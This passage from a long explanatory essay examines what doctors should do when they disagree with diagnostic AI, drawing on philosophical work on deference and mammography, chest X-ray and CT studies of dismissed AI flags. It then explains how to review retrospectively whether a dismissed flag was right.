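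Elga thinks complete deference is rarely reasonable. If a trusted forecaster predicted that it would rain eggplants, you would conclude that something had gone wrong with the forecaster. Likewise, a radiologist would ignore the AI's mark on a patient's pacemaker, however good the AI's record.

### Trusting a system that gives no reasons

Some researchers try to make opaque software easier to trust with tools that reconstruct why it gave a particular output. Pozzi and colleagues are cautious about these tools, citing work suggesting that explanations may not improve users' understanding and may even give them a false sense of justification.

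According to Pozzi and colleagues, Durán and Jongsma (2021) propose reliability indicators, evidence from outside the algorithm that helps a user judge whether believing its output is justified, even though its workings stay hidden. On this view, a radiologist doesn't need to know why the software marked a spot, just as someone using litmus paper doesn't need to know the chemistry.

Evidence that the system is reliable has to come from outside the system. Elga mentions an objection to reliabilism, the theory that a reliable method can give people knowledge even if they don't know it is reliable. If the theory were true, you could look at several red walls, conclude each time that your eyes had got the colour right, and decide that your colour vision was reliable without checking it against anything else. A department would make nearly the same mistake if it judged its software by how often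 radiologists agreed with it after seeing its marks. Biopsies and follow-up are a proper check, but they need to come from similar patients and equipment, since the make of X-ray machine can change how often the software flags an image.

### The right to overrule

Many laws and guidelines give people the power to reject an AI's output. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, people who oversee a high-risk system must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to "disregard, override or reverse" its output in any particular situation. Pozzi and colleagues find similar provisions in guidance from the World Health Organization (2021) and the American Medical Association (2024). The broader idea of meaningful human control comes from debates about autonomous weapons, where its supporters wanted people to remain morally responsible for what the weapons did.

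Responsibility is also the strongest argument for letting doctors overrule AI, because a patient harmed by a decision can hold a doctor to account but not software. Pozzi and colleagues add that a human veto can stop some AI errors and may make patients more willing to accept the technology.

Their main objection is that these rules don't specify when a doctor should overrule the AI. One international guideline, for example, calls for mechanisms to overrule AI predictions "when necessary" without defining "necessary". A doctor who dislikes algorithms could reject good advice and still comply. In the invented case, the radiologist would have complied whether they dismissed the mark or recalled the woman.

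Overruling can also do harm. In 2015, five people were seriously injured on a rollercoaster at Alton Towers, a British theme park, because a human had overruled a computerised safety system. Pozzi and colleagues use this example because researchers have documented few cases of patients harmed when a doctor wrongly overruled a medical AI. Such cases may be hard to find, since the harm from dismissing a flag usually doesn't show until much later.

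These objections apply to using the right to overrule as a rule for settling disagreements, not to the right itself. A radiologist needs that right if most flags raised only by the AI are false alarms, but having it doesn't determine how often to use it.

### Asking another doctor

Kempt and Nagel proposed their "rule of disagreement" in a 2022 paper. They explain in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* that, under the rule, a doctor makes a diagnosis and then consults the AI. If the AI agrees, the doctor may proceed. If it disagrees, another doctor breaks the tie.

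Kempt and Nagel base the rule on how second opinions work between doctors. If a second doctor persuades the first to change a correct diagnosis, both share the blame. Software can't share the blame, and it often can't explain its conclusion. The rule therefore lets the AI prompt a further check but gives it no responsibility for the diagnosis. They admit that a doctor could look at the AI's answer first and fit the diagnosis to it. One remedy they suggest is a system that only reacts to the doctor's diagnosis.

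Jongsma and Sand's reply, *Agree to disagree* (2022), sets out the premises behind the rule. A doctor must justify the final choice after a disagreement, two doctors can find the source of their disagreement by discussing their reasons, and an opaque AI can't take part in that discussion. The subtitle refers to a "symmetry of burden of proof", meaning that agreement needs justifying too. Pozzi and colleagues, who include Jongsma and Sand, argue that a doctor and an AI can agree for different reasons and both be wrong. They cite Rosenbacke and colleagues (2025), who call this "false confirmation" and warn that it can strengthen a doctor's belief in a mistaken diagnosis.

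In the screening example, if the reader and the AI share blind spots, they disagree about 1,132 of the 10,000 women, 9 of whom have cancer. They both clear another 8,791, and 9 of those have cancer too. A rule that sends only disagreements to another doctor leaves the second group unchecked, so it can't catch 9 of the 18 cancers that the reader, the AI or both missed.

But if the extra doctor has limited time, the rule is still a sensible way to use it. About 1 in 126 women in the first group has cancer, compared with about 1 in 977 in the second. Pozzi and colleagues say that treating agreement and disagreement differently is unwarranted without prior knowledge of who is right. But a screening service can know where the remaining cancers are concentrated, which is more useful. It could also check a small random sample of cases where both agreed, to estimate how many cancers the rule misses.

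It is less clear that a third reader adds an exchange of reasons. The two doctors can discuss the image with each other but not with the software, so the original disagreement remains. If the third reader works alone, there is no discussion at all. The third reader may also share the first doctor's blind spots. Kelly warns that agreement among many people is weak evidence if they didn't reach their opinion independently. Two radiologists with similar training who look at the same dense breast are only partly independent, and a third reader who already knows the first one's verdict is less so.

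### A disagreement about treatment

Pozzi and colleagues reject all three as general rules, though they accept that each may be right in some situations. Their main example is a 75-year-old with chronic kidney disease and a history of bleeding in the gut, who has sudden shortness of breath and mild chest pain. A CT scan shows a small clot in one of the lung's minor arteries. A hypothetical AI called PE-TER recommends a full dose of blood thinners. Dr Parker, an experienced doctor, would rather monitor the patient closely without treatment. Untreated clots in the lung can kill, but small ones may not always need treatment, and blood thinners can cause serious bleeding. Clinical guidelines don't settle the matter.

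If Dr Parker defers, she ignores what she learned from seeing the patient, who looks stable and is worried about bleeding after bad experiences with blood thinners. If she overrules PE-TER, she may lose useful information about how similar patients fared. Consulting another doctor would take time the patient may not have, and that doctor might recommend a third treatment. Pozzi and colleagues suggest that she could instead choose a short course of blood thinners, which takes account of both views.

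Pozzi and colleagues argue that the right response depends on why Dr Parker and PE-TER disagree. They may have different evidence, weigh the same evidence differently, or put different values on the possible outcomes. Both recommendations may even be cautious, with the AI's guarding against the clot and the doctor's against a bleed. Pozzi and colleagues conclude that no standard protocol could handle every case. In a shorter piece, *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi and Jongsma leave open which disagreements need resolving and whether the doctor should tell the patient about them.

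The example is less relevant to detecting disease than to treating it, because Dr Parker can choose a dose between two extremes, whereas a woman either has a cancer at the marked spot or doesn't. A radiologist who faces hundreds of spots that only the AI flagged also can't think each one through from scratch, and needs at least a default rule.

Their point about the sources of disagreement still applies to mammograms. A radiologist may have information from earlier images that the software lacks, or may interpret the image the same way but use a different threshold for recall. Both readers can also be partly right. When the software marks a cancer along with other places, as it did for some of the women in the study by Warren and colleagues, the radiologist would be right to dismiss every mark except the one on the cancer.

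Pozzi and colleagues are less convincing when they suggest that a doctor and an AI count as independent sources if they track different indicators. The study of breast cancer survivors showed that doctors and AI tend to miss the same cancers on mammograms.

### Once the AI has been proved right

Suppose a biopsy and a comparison of the images confirm that the mark in the invented case was on the cancer. On Elga's view, the dismissal may still have been reasonable at the time, because that depended on how often such flags are right. But the biopsy gives the radiologist a result that doesn't depend on either party's judgment, which the two friends at the races never had. The radiologist can therefore use it to reassess the software without the circularity Elga objects to.

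For Kelly, how to judge the radiologist depends largely on what the original mammogram showed. If it contained good evidence of cancer, the radiologist misjudged that evidence, and the biopsy only revealed the mistake. Otherwise, the normal reading was a reasonable belief that turned out to be false.

A supporter of deference will say that the radiologist should have followed the software. That advice would also have meant recalling the healthy women the software flagged, and one confirmed cancer does not reduce their number. A supporter of human oversight can accept that the radiologist chose wrongly and still defend the radiologist's right to decide and responsibility for the decision. Pozzi and colleagues would want to know why the two readings differed, since a missing earlier image calls for a different remedy from an overlooked shadow.

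Under the rule of disagreement, the radiologist was wrong to dismiss the mark without asking anyone else. Another doctor might have caught the cancer, but might equally have agreed with the first, as some pairs of readers did in the study by Warren and colleagues.

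## What became of AI findings that human readers dismissed

Several research teams have studied cases in which a human reader overruled the software. In studies that waited to see whether cancer appeared, some of the dismissed marks turned out to be right. When another radiologist settled the disagreement instead, that radiologist nearly always sided with the human reader. This doesn't necessarily mean the software was less accurate in those studies, because it has little chance of being judged correct when the reference standard is a human opinion.

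### What arbitration removed

Warren and colleagues have the most complete follow-up. For old screens from two London services, they kept the first human reader's verdict and replaced the second reader's with that of Google's software. Working in pairs, 22 NHS readers settled the cases that needed arbitration. Each pair looked at the mammogram and any previous one before seeing the software's boxes and the first reader's notes. The pairs also arbitrated cases from the original two human readers, so the software can be compared with the person it would replace. No decision affected a patient, and the researchers already knew which 723 women had received a cancer diagnosis within 39 months.

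The table shows how many of those women were flagged by at least one of the two readers, and how many were still marked for recall after arbitration. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| When doctors found the cancer | Women | Human and AI: flagged | Human and AI: recalled | Two humans: flagged | Two humans: recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the screen | 352 | 349 | 325 | 352 | 326 |
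| Between screens | 136 | 44 | 12 | 21 | 8 |
| At the next screening round | 235 | 80 | 19 | 30 | 13 |
| Total | 723 | 473 | 356 | 403 | 347 |

When the software was the second reader, arbitration cut sensitivity from 32.4% to 8.8% for interval cancers and from 34.0% to 8.1% for cancers found at the next round. It raised specificity from 88.2% to 96.8%, which prevented about 3,860 false recalls among the 44,879 women without cancer. But it also lost 117 cancer detections, one for every 33 false recalls it prevented.

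Before arbitration, the human reader and the software together had flagged 70 more cancers than the two human readers, but afterwards the difference was only 9. The software had flagged a good number of cancers that people would not find for months or years, and the pairs of readers who reviewed its marks did not recall most of the women who had them.

Arbitration between two human readers also dismisses some cancers. Here it dismissed 56 and prevented about 2,330 false recalls, or about 42 for each cancer. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* describes a programme in which two radiologists read every mammogram independently. Women whose mammograms were dismissed in a consensus discussion had higher odds of a later cancer than women whom both readers had cleared. A dismissed flag is therefore still a weak sign of higher risk, even when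 a person raised it.

The software had flagged 93 of the 117 lost cancers, and only the first reader had flagged the other 24. The pairs also overruled the software on 2,307 women without cancer, so 3.9% of the 2,400 AI flags they dismissed belonged to women with cancer. This is above the 2% recall threshold in the earlier example, where finding one cancer was worth 49 needless work-ups, so on this figure alone the pairs should have recalled all 2,400 women.

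### Marks in the wrong place

The 3.9% overstates how often the software was right, because it includes women whose cancer was somewhere other than the mark. Of the 84 women whose cancer location was known, the software had marked at least one cancer in 48 (57%). If the same share applies to all 93, about 53 of the 2,400 dismissed flags (2.2%) were on a cancer.

Recalling all 2,400 women would then have meant about 44 needless work-ups for each of the 53 correctly marked cancers. That is just acceptable if finding one cancer justifies 49 needless work-ups, but only if further tests would have confirmed all 53 at the time. This is unlikely, because some came to light three years later. The pairs' decisions were therefore defensible overall, although a better rule might have caught some of these cancers.

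The clearest cases of the AI being right and the doctors wrong are those of the 24 women in whom it had marked only the cancer. These cases make up 1% of the dismissed flags.

In other counts, the AI also marked the correct site in close to 57% of the cancers it flagged. Kelly and colleagues reported 58% for interval cancers and 53% for flagged cancers from the next screening round. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* covers 46 interval cancers that followed screening with tomosynthesis, which images the breast in thin layers. The software gave 27 of these examinations an intermediate or high risk score and marked the true site in 16 of those 27 (59%).

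*Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* reported a lower share among women who had had breast surgery or had a biopsy clip in the breast. The software gave 10 of 18 interval cancers an intermediate or elevated score but marked the cancer in only 3 of those 10. The software may tend to mark scars and clips, but 10 cases are too few to show that it does.

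These figures give a starting estimate for the invented case, where the mark and the cancer were in the same breast. In the study by Kelly and colleagues, 88% of the flagged interval cancers had a mark in the correct breast, and the figures together imply that such a mark is on the cancer about two times in three. Until somebody compares the images, there is roughly a one in three chance that the radiologist was right to dismiss that mark.

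The London pairs may have dismissed marks that were on a cancer because the same images also had more false marks than usual. The images of the 93 women had an average of 1.27 boxes in places without cancer, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer. Earlier mammograms may also have influenced the pairs. They were available for 75% of the 93 women but only 51% of all the cases that the pairs arbitrated with the software. Where an earlier mammogram was available, the pairs said in about two-thirds of cases that it had affected their decision. A slow-growing cancer can look unchanged from one mammogram to the next and so be mistaken for something harmless. After the study, 12 of the 21 readers who answered a survey said they considered the software unreliable when earlier images existed.

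The cancers that readers dismiss are often hard to see. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers dismissed 13 cancers that the software had flagged. Most were small masses or subtle asymmetries, with a median size of 11 mm. In one case, the software had also marked a harmless spot in the other breast.

### When the recalls were real

The London readers knew that no patient depended on their decisions. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial in Stockholm, radiologists made the same kind of decision about women who were waiting for a result (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*). Two radiologists and Lunit's software independently read the mammograms of 55,581 women. If any of them flagged a mammogram, two radiologists discussed it and decided whether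 to recall the woman. During the discussion, they could see the software's marks and scores, including how far a score was above the operating threshold of 53.4.

*Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, a later analysis of 54,991 women by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, separates the flags by who raised them. The last column of the table shows the number of cancers divided by the number of all flags, rather than by the number of recalls.

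| Who flagged the mammogram | Flags | Recalled | Cancers found | Share of recalled women with cancer | Cancers found as a share of all flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22% | 1.0% |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4% | 0.5% |
| Two radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5% | 1.4% |
| One radiologist and the AI | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25% | 9.7% |
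| Two radiologists and the AI | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34% | 28% |

The 22% covers only the 86 women who remained after the radiologists had dismissed 1,800 other AI-only flags, presumably the least convincing ones, so it is not the software's overall hit rate. The trial found cancer in 1.0% of all the mammograms that the software alone flagged, close to the 0.9% in the earlier screening example with shared blind spots, and in 0.5% of those that one radiologist alone flagged.

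The true rates may be higher, because women whose flags the readers dismissed in discussion had no further tests (verification bias). Dembrower and colleagues point out that, for the same reason, a trial of this design cannot measure sensitivity or specificity. If 1 in 100 of the 1,800 dismissed AI-only flags were for a woman with cancer, that would add 18 cancers and raise the software's rate from 1.0% to 2.0%. There could also be missed cancers among the dismissed flags raised by a single radiologist.

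Counting interval cancers would show how many cancers the discussion missed. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, the team planned to do this once enough time had passed, but it does not appear to have published the count by October 2026. Until it does, the trial shows what the radiologists did with the software's flags, but not how many of their dismissals were mistakes.

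The gap in cancer yield, 22% for AI-only flags against 3.4% for flags from a single radiologist, suggests that the radiologists demanded more evidence before acting on a flag from the software, but average yields don't prove it. If they had recalled 14.2% of the AI-only flags after discussion, as they did for single-radiologist flags, they would have recalled 268 women instead of 86. Even if none of the extra 182 women had cancer, the yield would have been 7%, still twice that for a single radiologist. The high yield doesn't show whether recalling more of these women would have found more cancers. According to AuntMinnie, the researchers also acknowledge that the radiologists may have recalled fewer of them because the signs on their mammograms were less obvious, rather than because the radiologists mistrusted the software.

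The type of cancer also affects the comparison. Some of the cancers were in situ, meaning they had not spread beyond the milk ducts, and some cancers of this kind never become dangerous. For invasive cancer alone, Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* gives yields of 13% for AI-only flags and about 3% for flags from one radiologist, which reduces the gap from more than sixfold to about fourfold.

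Some of the AI-only recalls led to diagnoses of invasive cancer. A 55-year-old woman whom neither radiologist had flagged had a 9 mm invasive tumour that had already reached a lymph node. The software had scored her mammogram 73. A 49-year-old woman had a 6 mm invasive tumour and a score of 54, so a slightly higher threshold would have removed the flag that led to her diagnosis.

In the discussion, radiologists also overruled the software by recalling 623 women whom only radiologists had flagged. Of these women, 18 had cancer. The software was right about the other 605, who were healthy but were recalled even though the radiologists could see their low scores. That is about 34 needless recalls for each cancer found, compared with between 3 and 4 when only the software had flagged the woman. A department that wants to know whether it gives its software enough weight should count both kinds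 of disagreement, because here the software could have spared far more women a needless recall than it could have led to a diagnosis.

### Lung cancers after a disputed X-ray

On chest X-rays, the clearest follow-up comes from LungIMPACT, a randomised trial at five English hospital trusts described in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026). It tested whether patients were diagnosed sooner if X-rays flagged as abnormal by the software qXR went to the front of the queue. They were not: the median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with priority and 46 without. The people reporting the X-rays could see the software's marks in both arms, so the trial also recorded which marks they rejected.

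The software and the report differed on 28,261 of the 93,326 X-rays, or 30.3%. The share is high partly because qXR looks for 29 kinds of abnormality and a difference on any of them counted. For example, an X-ray counted if both listed a suspicious shadow in the lung but only one listed an enlarged heart.

Experienced radiologists and reporting radiographers (radiographers trained to interpret images) then reviewed 26,505 of the 28,261 disputed X-rays. The paper's abstract says 6,750, or 23.9%, had findings that needed action. That appears to be too high, because it is the total minus the 21,511 X-rays without such findings, and so includes 1,756 that nobody reviewed. The recommendations listed in the paper add up to 4,994, or 18.8% of the X-rays reviewed. The reviewers suspected lung cancer in 672 of these, and 232 cancers were later diagnosed.

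The researchers also sorted the trial's 558 lung cancers by whether the human reporter and the software had called the X-ray normal or abnormal. Both had called it abnormal in 450 cases and normal in 33. Only the software had called it abnormal in 53 cases, and only the reporter had in 22. The median time to diagnosis was 38 days when both had called the X-ray abnormal, 50 days when only the reporter had, and 106 days when only the software had.

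So more than twice as many cancers followed an abnormality that only the software reported. This is good evidence that dismissed marks can matter, but it doesn't show that the software is more often right in a disagreement. To judge that, we would also need to know how many healthy patients had the same combination of results. The software may also have marked the wrong thing in some of the 53, because any abnormal finding counted, even an enlarged heart. Woznitza and colleagues knew of only a few cases where review showed that the reporter had definitely made an error, and they had not yet fully analysed those cases.

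The difference between 106 and 50 days mostly reflects who can order the next test. An abnormal report can lead straight to a CT scan, but a mark that the reporter rejects leads to no further test until symptoms or another doctor prompt one. Some of the 53 cancers might have been found two months earlier if someone had acted on the software's mark. Others may have been too faint on the X-ray to justify a scan.

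The software's record may also be better than it appears from the 53. If a reporter noticed a tumour only because qXR had marked it, the case went into the group of 450 as an agreement. The trial's data do not distinguish those cancers from the ones the reporter would have found unaided.

The rows of another table in the paper can't be added up to count vindicated marks, although they seem to show far more of them. The software reported a nodule that the researchers counted as false on 5,783 X-rays, and 150 lung cancers followed. For opacities, which are cloudy areas in the lung, the numbers are 11,284 X-rays and 107 cancers. The sum, 257, is not the number of times the software was right, because each row sorts the same 387 cancers by a different finding. A tumour that the software labelled both a nodule and an opacity can be a false nodule in one row and a true opacity in another. Even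 the row for enlarged hearts has 18 lung cancers after supposedly false marks, and the software didn't find those cancers by reporting an enlarged heart.

In the nodule row, cancer followed 2.6% of the marks that the researchers counted as false, compared with 0.7% of the X-rays on which neither the software nor the human readers who set the standard found a nodule. Other abnormalities on the marked X-rays may explain part of the difference.

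### When another radiologist decides who was right

Software does much worse when a radiologist settles the disagreement. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* (Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy, 2026) compared a nodule detector's output with the radiologists' reports on 650 chest CT scans at a Boston hospital. The two differed on 546 scans, or 84%. A chest radiologist with 21 years' experience reviewed the disputed scans and sided with the original report on all but two.

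Many of these disputes were minor. A scan counted as discordant if the software and the report differed on the number, size, type or position of the nodules. Of the 546 discordant scans, 206 involved only nodules or details that would not affect the patient's care. The researchers classed the other 340 as potentially important, but two of their published examples from that group are nodules of 4 mm and 2 mm, while their definition generally starts at 6 mm for solid nodules.

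The study's design also accounts for much of the 544 to 2 score. The radiologists had already seen the software's output when they wrote their reports, and any of its findings they accepted counted as an agreement. The reviewer therefore judged disputes over findings that a specialist had already seen and rejected. The reviewer was one of the three researchers and could see both the report and the software's output, and the verdicts were not checked against biopsies or later scans. Sodhi-Kalra and colleagues acknowledge that the radiologists' access to the software may have biased the results, but they think it made the software look better by increasing agreement. That is plausible for the 84%, but it doesn't apply to who was right in the remaining disputes.

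A short calculation shows how large the effect can be. Let p be the share of dismissed AI marks that really show disease. Let s be the chance that a reviewer recognises such a mark as disease, and f the chance that the reviewer accepts a harmless mark by mistake. The share of marks that the reviewer counts as correct is then

p × s + (1 − p) × f

Suppose that 20% of the dismissed marks show disease, and that the reviewer recognises 30% of those and accepts 2% of the harmless ones. The reviewer would then judge 7.6% of the dismissed marks correct, although 20% were. A low recognition rate is realistic, because the reviewer is likely to share the first radiologist's blind spots. If the software could detect a kind of tumour that no radiologist can see, the reviewer would count every correct mark on those tumours as an error.

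Waiting for a diagnosis avoids this problem but can make the software look more accurate than it is, as the misplaced marks show. The results from London and from the Boston hospital are therefore probably biased in opposite directions, and they also come from different scans and products.

A human reference standard is more informative if the people who set it take no part in the dispute and have better information than those who do. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues, 2025) came closer to this, using X-rays of 48 children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a genetic condition that makes bones break easily. Two senior pediatric radiologists, who had access to earlier X-rays and the reason for each examination, agreed on where the fractures were. Seven other radiologists then read the images without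 that information, first alone and about two months later with the software's marks.

The researchers found 86 cases in which at least five of the seven radiologists, reading alone, had disagreed with the software about a fracture. The radiologists were right in 76 of them. The software had missed a fracture in 52 of those cases and marked one that wasn't there in the other 24. Of the 27 fractures that the software marked and at least five radiologists did not, only 3 were real, including a break at the top of the thigh bone that five of the radiologists had missed.

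This result is harder to dismiss than the one from Boston, because the radiologists had not seen the software's marks when they disagreed with it. The software's obvious weakness was that nobody had trained it specifically on children with brittle bones, whose old and healing fractures can look unusual. It was right on 75% of examinations, compared with 83% for the average radiologist. An earlier study had found it about 90% accurate in adults.

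But radiologists at work decide individually, not by a majority of five. When the seven radiologists read the images again with the software's marks, each changed their verdict on an average of 50 of the 336 images. About 37 of these changes brought them into agreement with the software, and 83% of those 37 were correct. In most, the radiologist withdrew a fracture they had wrongly reported. Average accuracy per examination rose from 83% to 91%, even though the software alone was worse than the radiologists. Some of the gain may come from reading the images a second time, since no group reread them without the software. Still, the software could be wrong in nearly nine in ten disagreements with a majority and remain useful to a single radiologist, who makes mistakes that most colleagues would not.

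LungIMPACT gives a rough check on how often human reviewers dismiss something that matters, because the researchers kept following patients after the review. The reviewers found nothing that needed action on 21,511 of the disputed X-rays, but 57 lung cancers were diagnosed among these patients during follow-up. That is about 1 in 380 X-rays, compared with 1 in 167 for the trial as a whole, so patients whose disputed X-rays the reviewers had cleared were less likely than average to have lung cancer.

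## Checking afterwards whether the AI was right

To find out whether the software was right in the invented case, the department has to re-examine the old mammogram. A radiologist who has seen where the cancer was can no longer judge fairly whether it was visible on that mammogram. So one person should collect the records and compare the software's mark with the cancer, while other radiologists re-read the mammogram without knowing the outcome or the mark.

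### Recovering the original output

Whoever collects the records needs the mammogram, any earlier images the radiologist could have consulted, the software's marks and scores, and the software version and operating threshold in use when the mammogram was read. If nobody saved the output, running the old mammogram through the department's current software can give a different answer from the original.

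Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran two versions of Transpara, which scores each examination from 1 to 10, on 117,709 Norwegian screening mammograms. Of the 200 examinations that preceded an interval cancer, the older version gave 90 a score of 10 and the newer one gave 89. Although the totals were nearly equal, 23 examinations had risen to a 10 and 24 had dropped below it. If a score of 10 counted as a flag, a department that re-ran these examinations on the newer version would wrongly credit or blame the older one in nearly a quarter of cases.

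Sometimes re-running the software is impossible. For *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) collected 242 Swiss mammograms that preceded an interval cancer. Their software could read only 119, because it was incompatible with some older X-ray machines.

### Matching the mark to the cancer

The next step is to compare the original mark with the place where the biopsy found cancer. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, for example, Moshina and colleagues counted a match if the software's highest-scoring region overlapped the cancer in at least one of the two standard views of the breast. If the cancer was invisible on the old images, they used ultrasound, MRI or other scans to work out where it had been.

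Ten of their 16 matches were in one view only. These are weaker evidence than matches in both views, because a mark can land on a cancer by chance. Suppose a randomly placed mark has a 10% chance of overlapping the cancer in each view. If the views were independent, there would be an overlap in at least one view 19% of the time (1 − 0.9 × 0.9), but in both only 1% of the time. The views are not fully independent because they show the same breast, so the true figure for both would be somewhat higher.

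Some of the AI marks in Koch, Larsen and colleagues (2024), *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?*, may have matched the cancer's location by chance. The study covers 120 interval cancers with a Transpara score of 10, and the software had marked 93 of them in the right place. For 25 of the 93, reviewers could see an obvious or significant sign of cancer on the old mammogram, and the mark matched in both views in 12 (48%). For the other 68, reviewers saw only a non-specific sign or nothing, and the mark matched in both views in 14 (21%). A department should therefore record how close the match was (same breast, same quarter of the breast or same spot) and whether the mark matched in both views.

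### Whether the cancer was there yet

A mark on the right spot means less if the tumour had not yet formed, or was too small to see, on the day of the screen. If a tumour grows at a steady rate, its earlier size follows from its size at diagnosis:

diameter at the screen = diameter at diagnosis ÷ 2^(t ÷ 3T)

Here t is the time between the screen and the diagnosis, and T is the time the tumour takes to double in volume. The 3 is there because a tumour's volume must double three times for its diameter to double once. Suppose the woman's lump measured 20 mm at diagnosis, 14 months after the screen. If its volume doubled every six months, it was about 12 mm across at the screen and could well have been visible. If it doubled every two months, it was about 4 mm across and much easier to miss.

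A department rarely knows how fast a tumour grew, and the interval between screen and diagnosis is a poor guide on its own. A cancer found at 14 months could be either missed or new. Moshina and colleagues found that 17 of the 19 cancers with no sign that warranted recall were diagnosed 13 to 24 months after the screen, which suggests that late diagnoses are often new tumours. But the data from Subelack and colleagues show no steady trend. Their reviewers judged that readers had potentially missed 15 of the 44 cancers found in the first year (34%), 8 of the 36 found at 13 to 18 months (22%), and 14 of the 39 found after that (36%).

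### Re-reading without knowing the outcome

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see a finding as obvious once you know the outcome. In radiology, it can affect what people see as well as how they judge it. Schill, Gray and Brady (2023), in *Visual hindsight bias for abnormal mammograms in radiologists*, showed 34 radiologists mammograms that contained either a mass or calcifications (specks of calcium) and asked which it was. They covered the images with varying amounts of noise. On the noisiest images, the radiologists' accuracy score was 0.60 if they had already seen the clear version and 0.55 if they had not, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The effect was small and disappeared when the researchers averaged over all noise levels. But the noisiest images are the most relevant here, because disputes about old mammograms are usually about faint signs.

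Chen, Littlefair and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of visual hindsight bias on radiologist perception*, found a similar bias on chest X-rays. Sixteen radiologists looked at 15 blurred X-rays, each with one nodule. They reduced the blur until they could see the nodule, then increased it until they no longer could. The blur levels at these two points differed significantly, and the bias was larger for faint nodules. When the researchers warned the radiologists about hindsight bias and repeated the experiment, the difference was no longer significant. Some radiologists may have remembered the nodules from the first round, which may explain part of this change.

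Hiding the outcome is a safer remedy than a warning, and it reduces the number of cancers reviewers call missed. In *Influence of review design on percentages of missed interval breast cancers* (2005), six radiologists reviewed the same 231 interval cancers under different conditions. They classified 20% of the cancers as missed when they read the old mammograms individually, mixed with normal ones and without knowing the outcome, and 36% when they knew the outcome. If a cancer counted as missed only when at least four of the six radiologists called it probably malignant, the share was 1.3%.

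A review needs to include normal scans because a reader given only old mammograms of women with cancer knows that there is something to find. *Radiological review of interval cancers in Stockholm* (McCann, 1999) summarises a study that mixed 59 interval cancers with 416 other mammograms, nearly all of them without cancer. Reviewers classified 12% to 15% of the interval cancers as missed, compared with 25% to 27% when they reviewed interval cancers alone. Two of the three reviewers chose the wrong place almost as often as the right one, so readers in a review need to mark what they see, as the software does. Normal scans also show how readily each reader recalls women, and in Stockholm the reviewers recalled between 3% and 11% of them.

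A review that includes too few normal scans may overstate how many cancers were missed. Subelack and colleagues mixed their 242 mammograms with only 90 normal ones, so nearly three-quarters of the set came from women who developed cancer. Of the 119 mammograms in the final analysis, 57 had received no grade above 1 (normal) at the original screening. In the review, all 119 received a grade of 2 or higher from at least one of the three readers. The final estimate that 31% were potentially missed is therefore probably too high.

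Just knowing that a reading is part of a review can make radiologists more suspicious. Gordon, Borugian and Warren-Burhenne (2006), in *A True Screening Environment for Review of Interval Breast Cancers*, changed the labels on 21 old mammograms and mixed them into radiologists' daily work, no more than one a day. The radiologists classified 3 of the 21 cancers as missed, compared with 6 in an ordinary blind review, where readers knew the purpose. The numbers are tiny, but the method suits a department that wants to check a single case.

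Suppose five colleagues read the hypothetical woman's mammogram this way. The share who recall her for the marked spot is a rough estimate of how likely another radiologist was to catch the cancer. If none recalls her, the sign was probably not obvious, but the estimate is imprecise with only five readers. Even if 45% of all radiologists would have recalled her, there is a 5% chance that none of the five would.

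### Classifying the cancer

Reviewers should look at the diagnostic images and classify the interval cancer only after the blind readings are on record. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) had their reviewers examine the old mammogram before the diagnostic one. It also helps to hide the software's mark until the reviewers have chosen a class, as Moshina and colleagues did, because a box around a faint shadow makes the shadow look more important.

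The table lists the usual classes and what each implies if a cancer appeared after the radiologist dismissed an AI flag. The last column assumes the AI had marked the spot where the cancer later appeared.

| Class | On the old mammogram | The radiologist | The AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading error | A clear sign of cancer | Overlooked or misjudged it | Right, for a reason people can check |
| Minimal signs, actionable | A subtle sign that could have justified recall | Made a debatable decision | Right, and a closer look could have helped |
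| Minimal signs, not actionable | A faint sign of a kind that is common in healthy women | Reasonably did not recall | May have detected the tumour, but would mark many harmless spots like it |
| True interval | No sign, though the cancer shows on the diagnostic mammogram | Made no visible error | Lucky, or detected a pattern people can't see |
| Occult | No sign, even on the diagnostic mammogram | Made no visible error | Lucky, or detected a pattern people can't see |
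| Technical error | Poor image, or the site lies outside it | May have failed to ask for a new image | Worked from the same faulty image, and cannot have marked a site outside it |

Reviews don't always define these categories the same way. *The detectability of breast cancer by screening mammography* counted technical faults and overlooked signs together as screening errors, so its share of errors is hard to compare with those in other reviews.

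The software can also miss what a radiologist misses. Moshina and colleagues classified 8 of their 46 interval cancers as reading errors, with an obvious sign at the cancer site. The software marked only 5 of the 8 correctly. It gave one of the others a low score and put its mark in the wrong place on the remaining two.

### What the software had flagged among missed cancers

*Mammographic classification of interval breast cancers and artificial intelligence performance* (Yu, Hoyt and colleagues, 2025) applied this classification at an American hospital. Among 184,935 screening mammograms from 2010 to 2019, the researchers found 148 that were followed by a cancer diagnosis within 12 months. At least three radiologists classified each cancer. The researchers then ran Transpara on the 148 mammograms and got usable scores for 131, counting a score of 8 or higher as a flag. The flag rates for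 occult and true interval cancers come from UCLA Health's *AI could help improve early detection of interval breast cancers*.

| Class | Share of the 148 cancers | Share the AI flagged |
|---|---|---|
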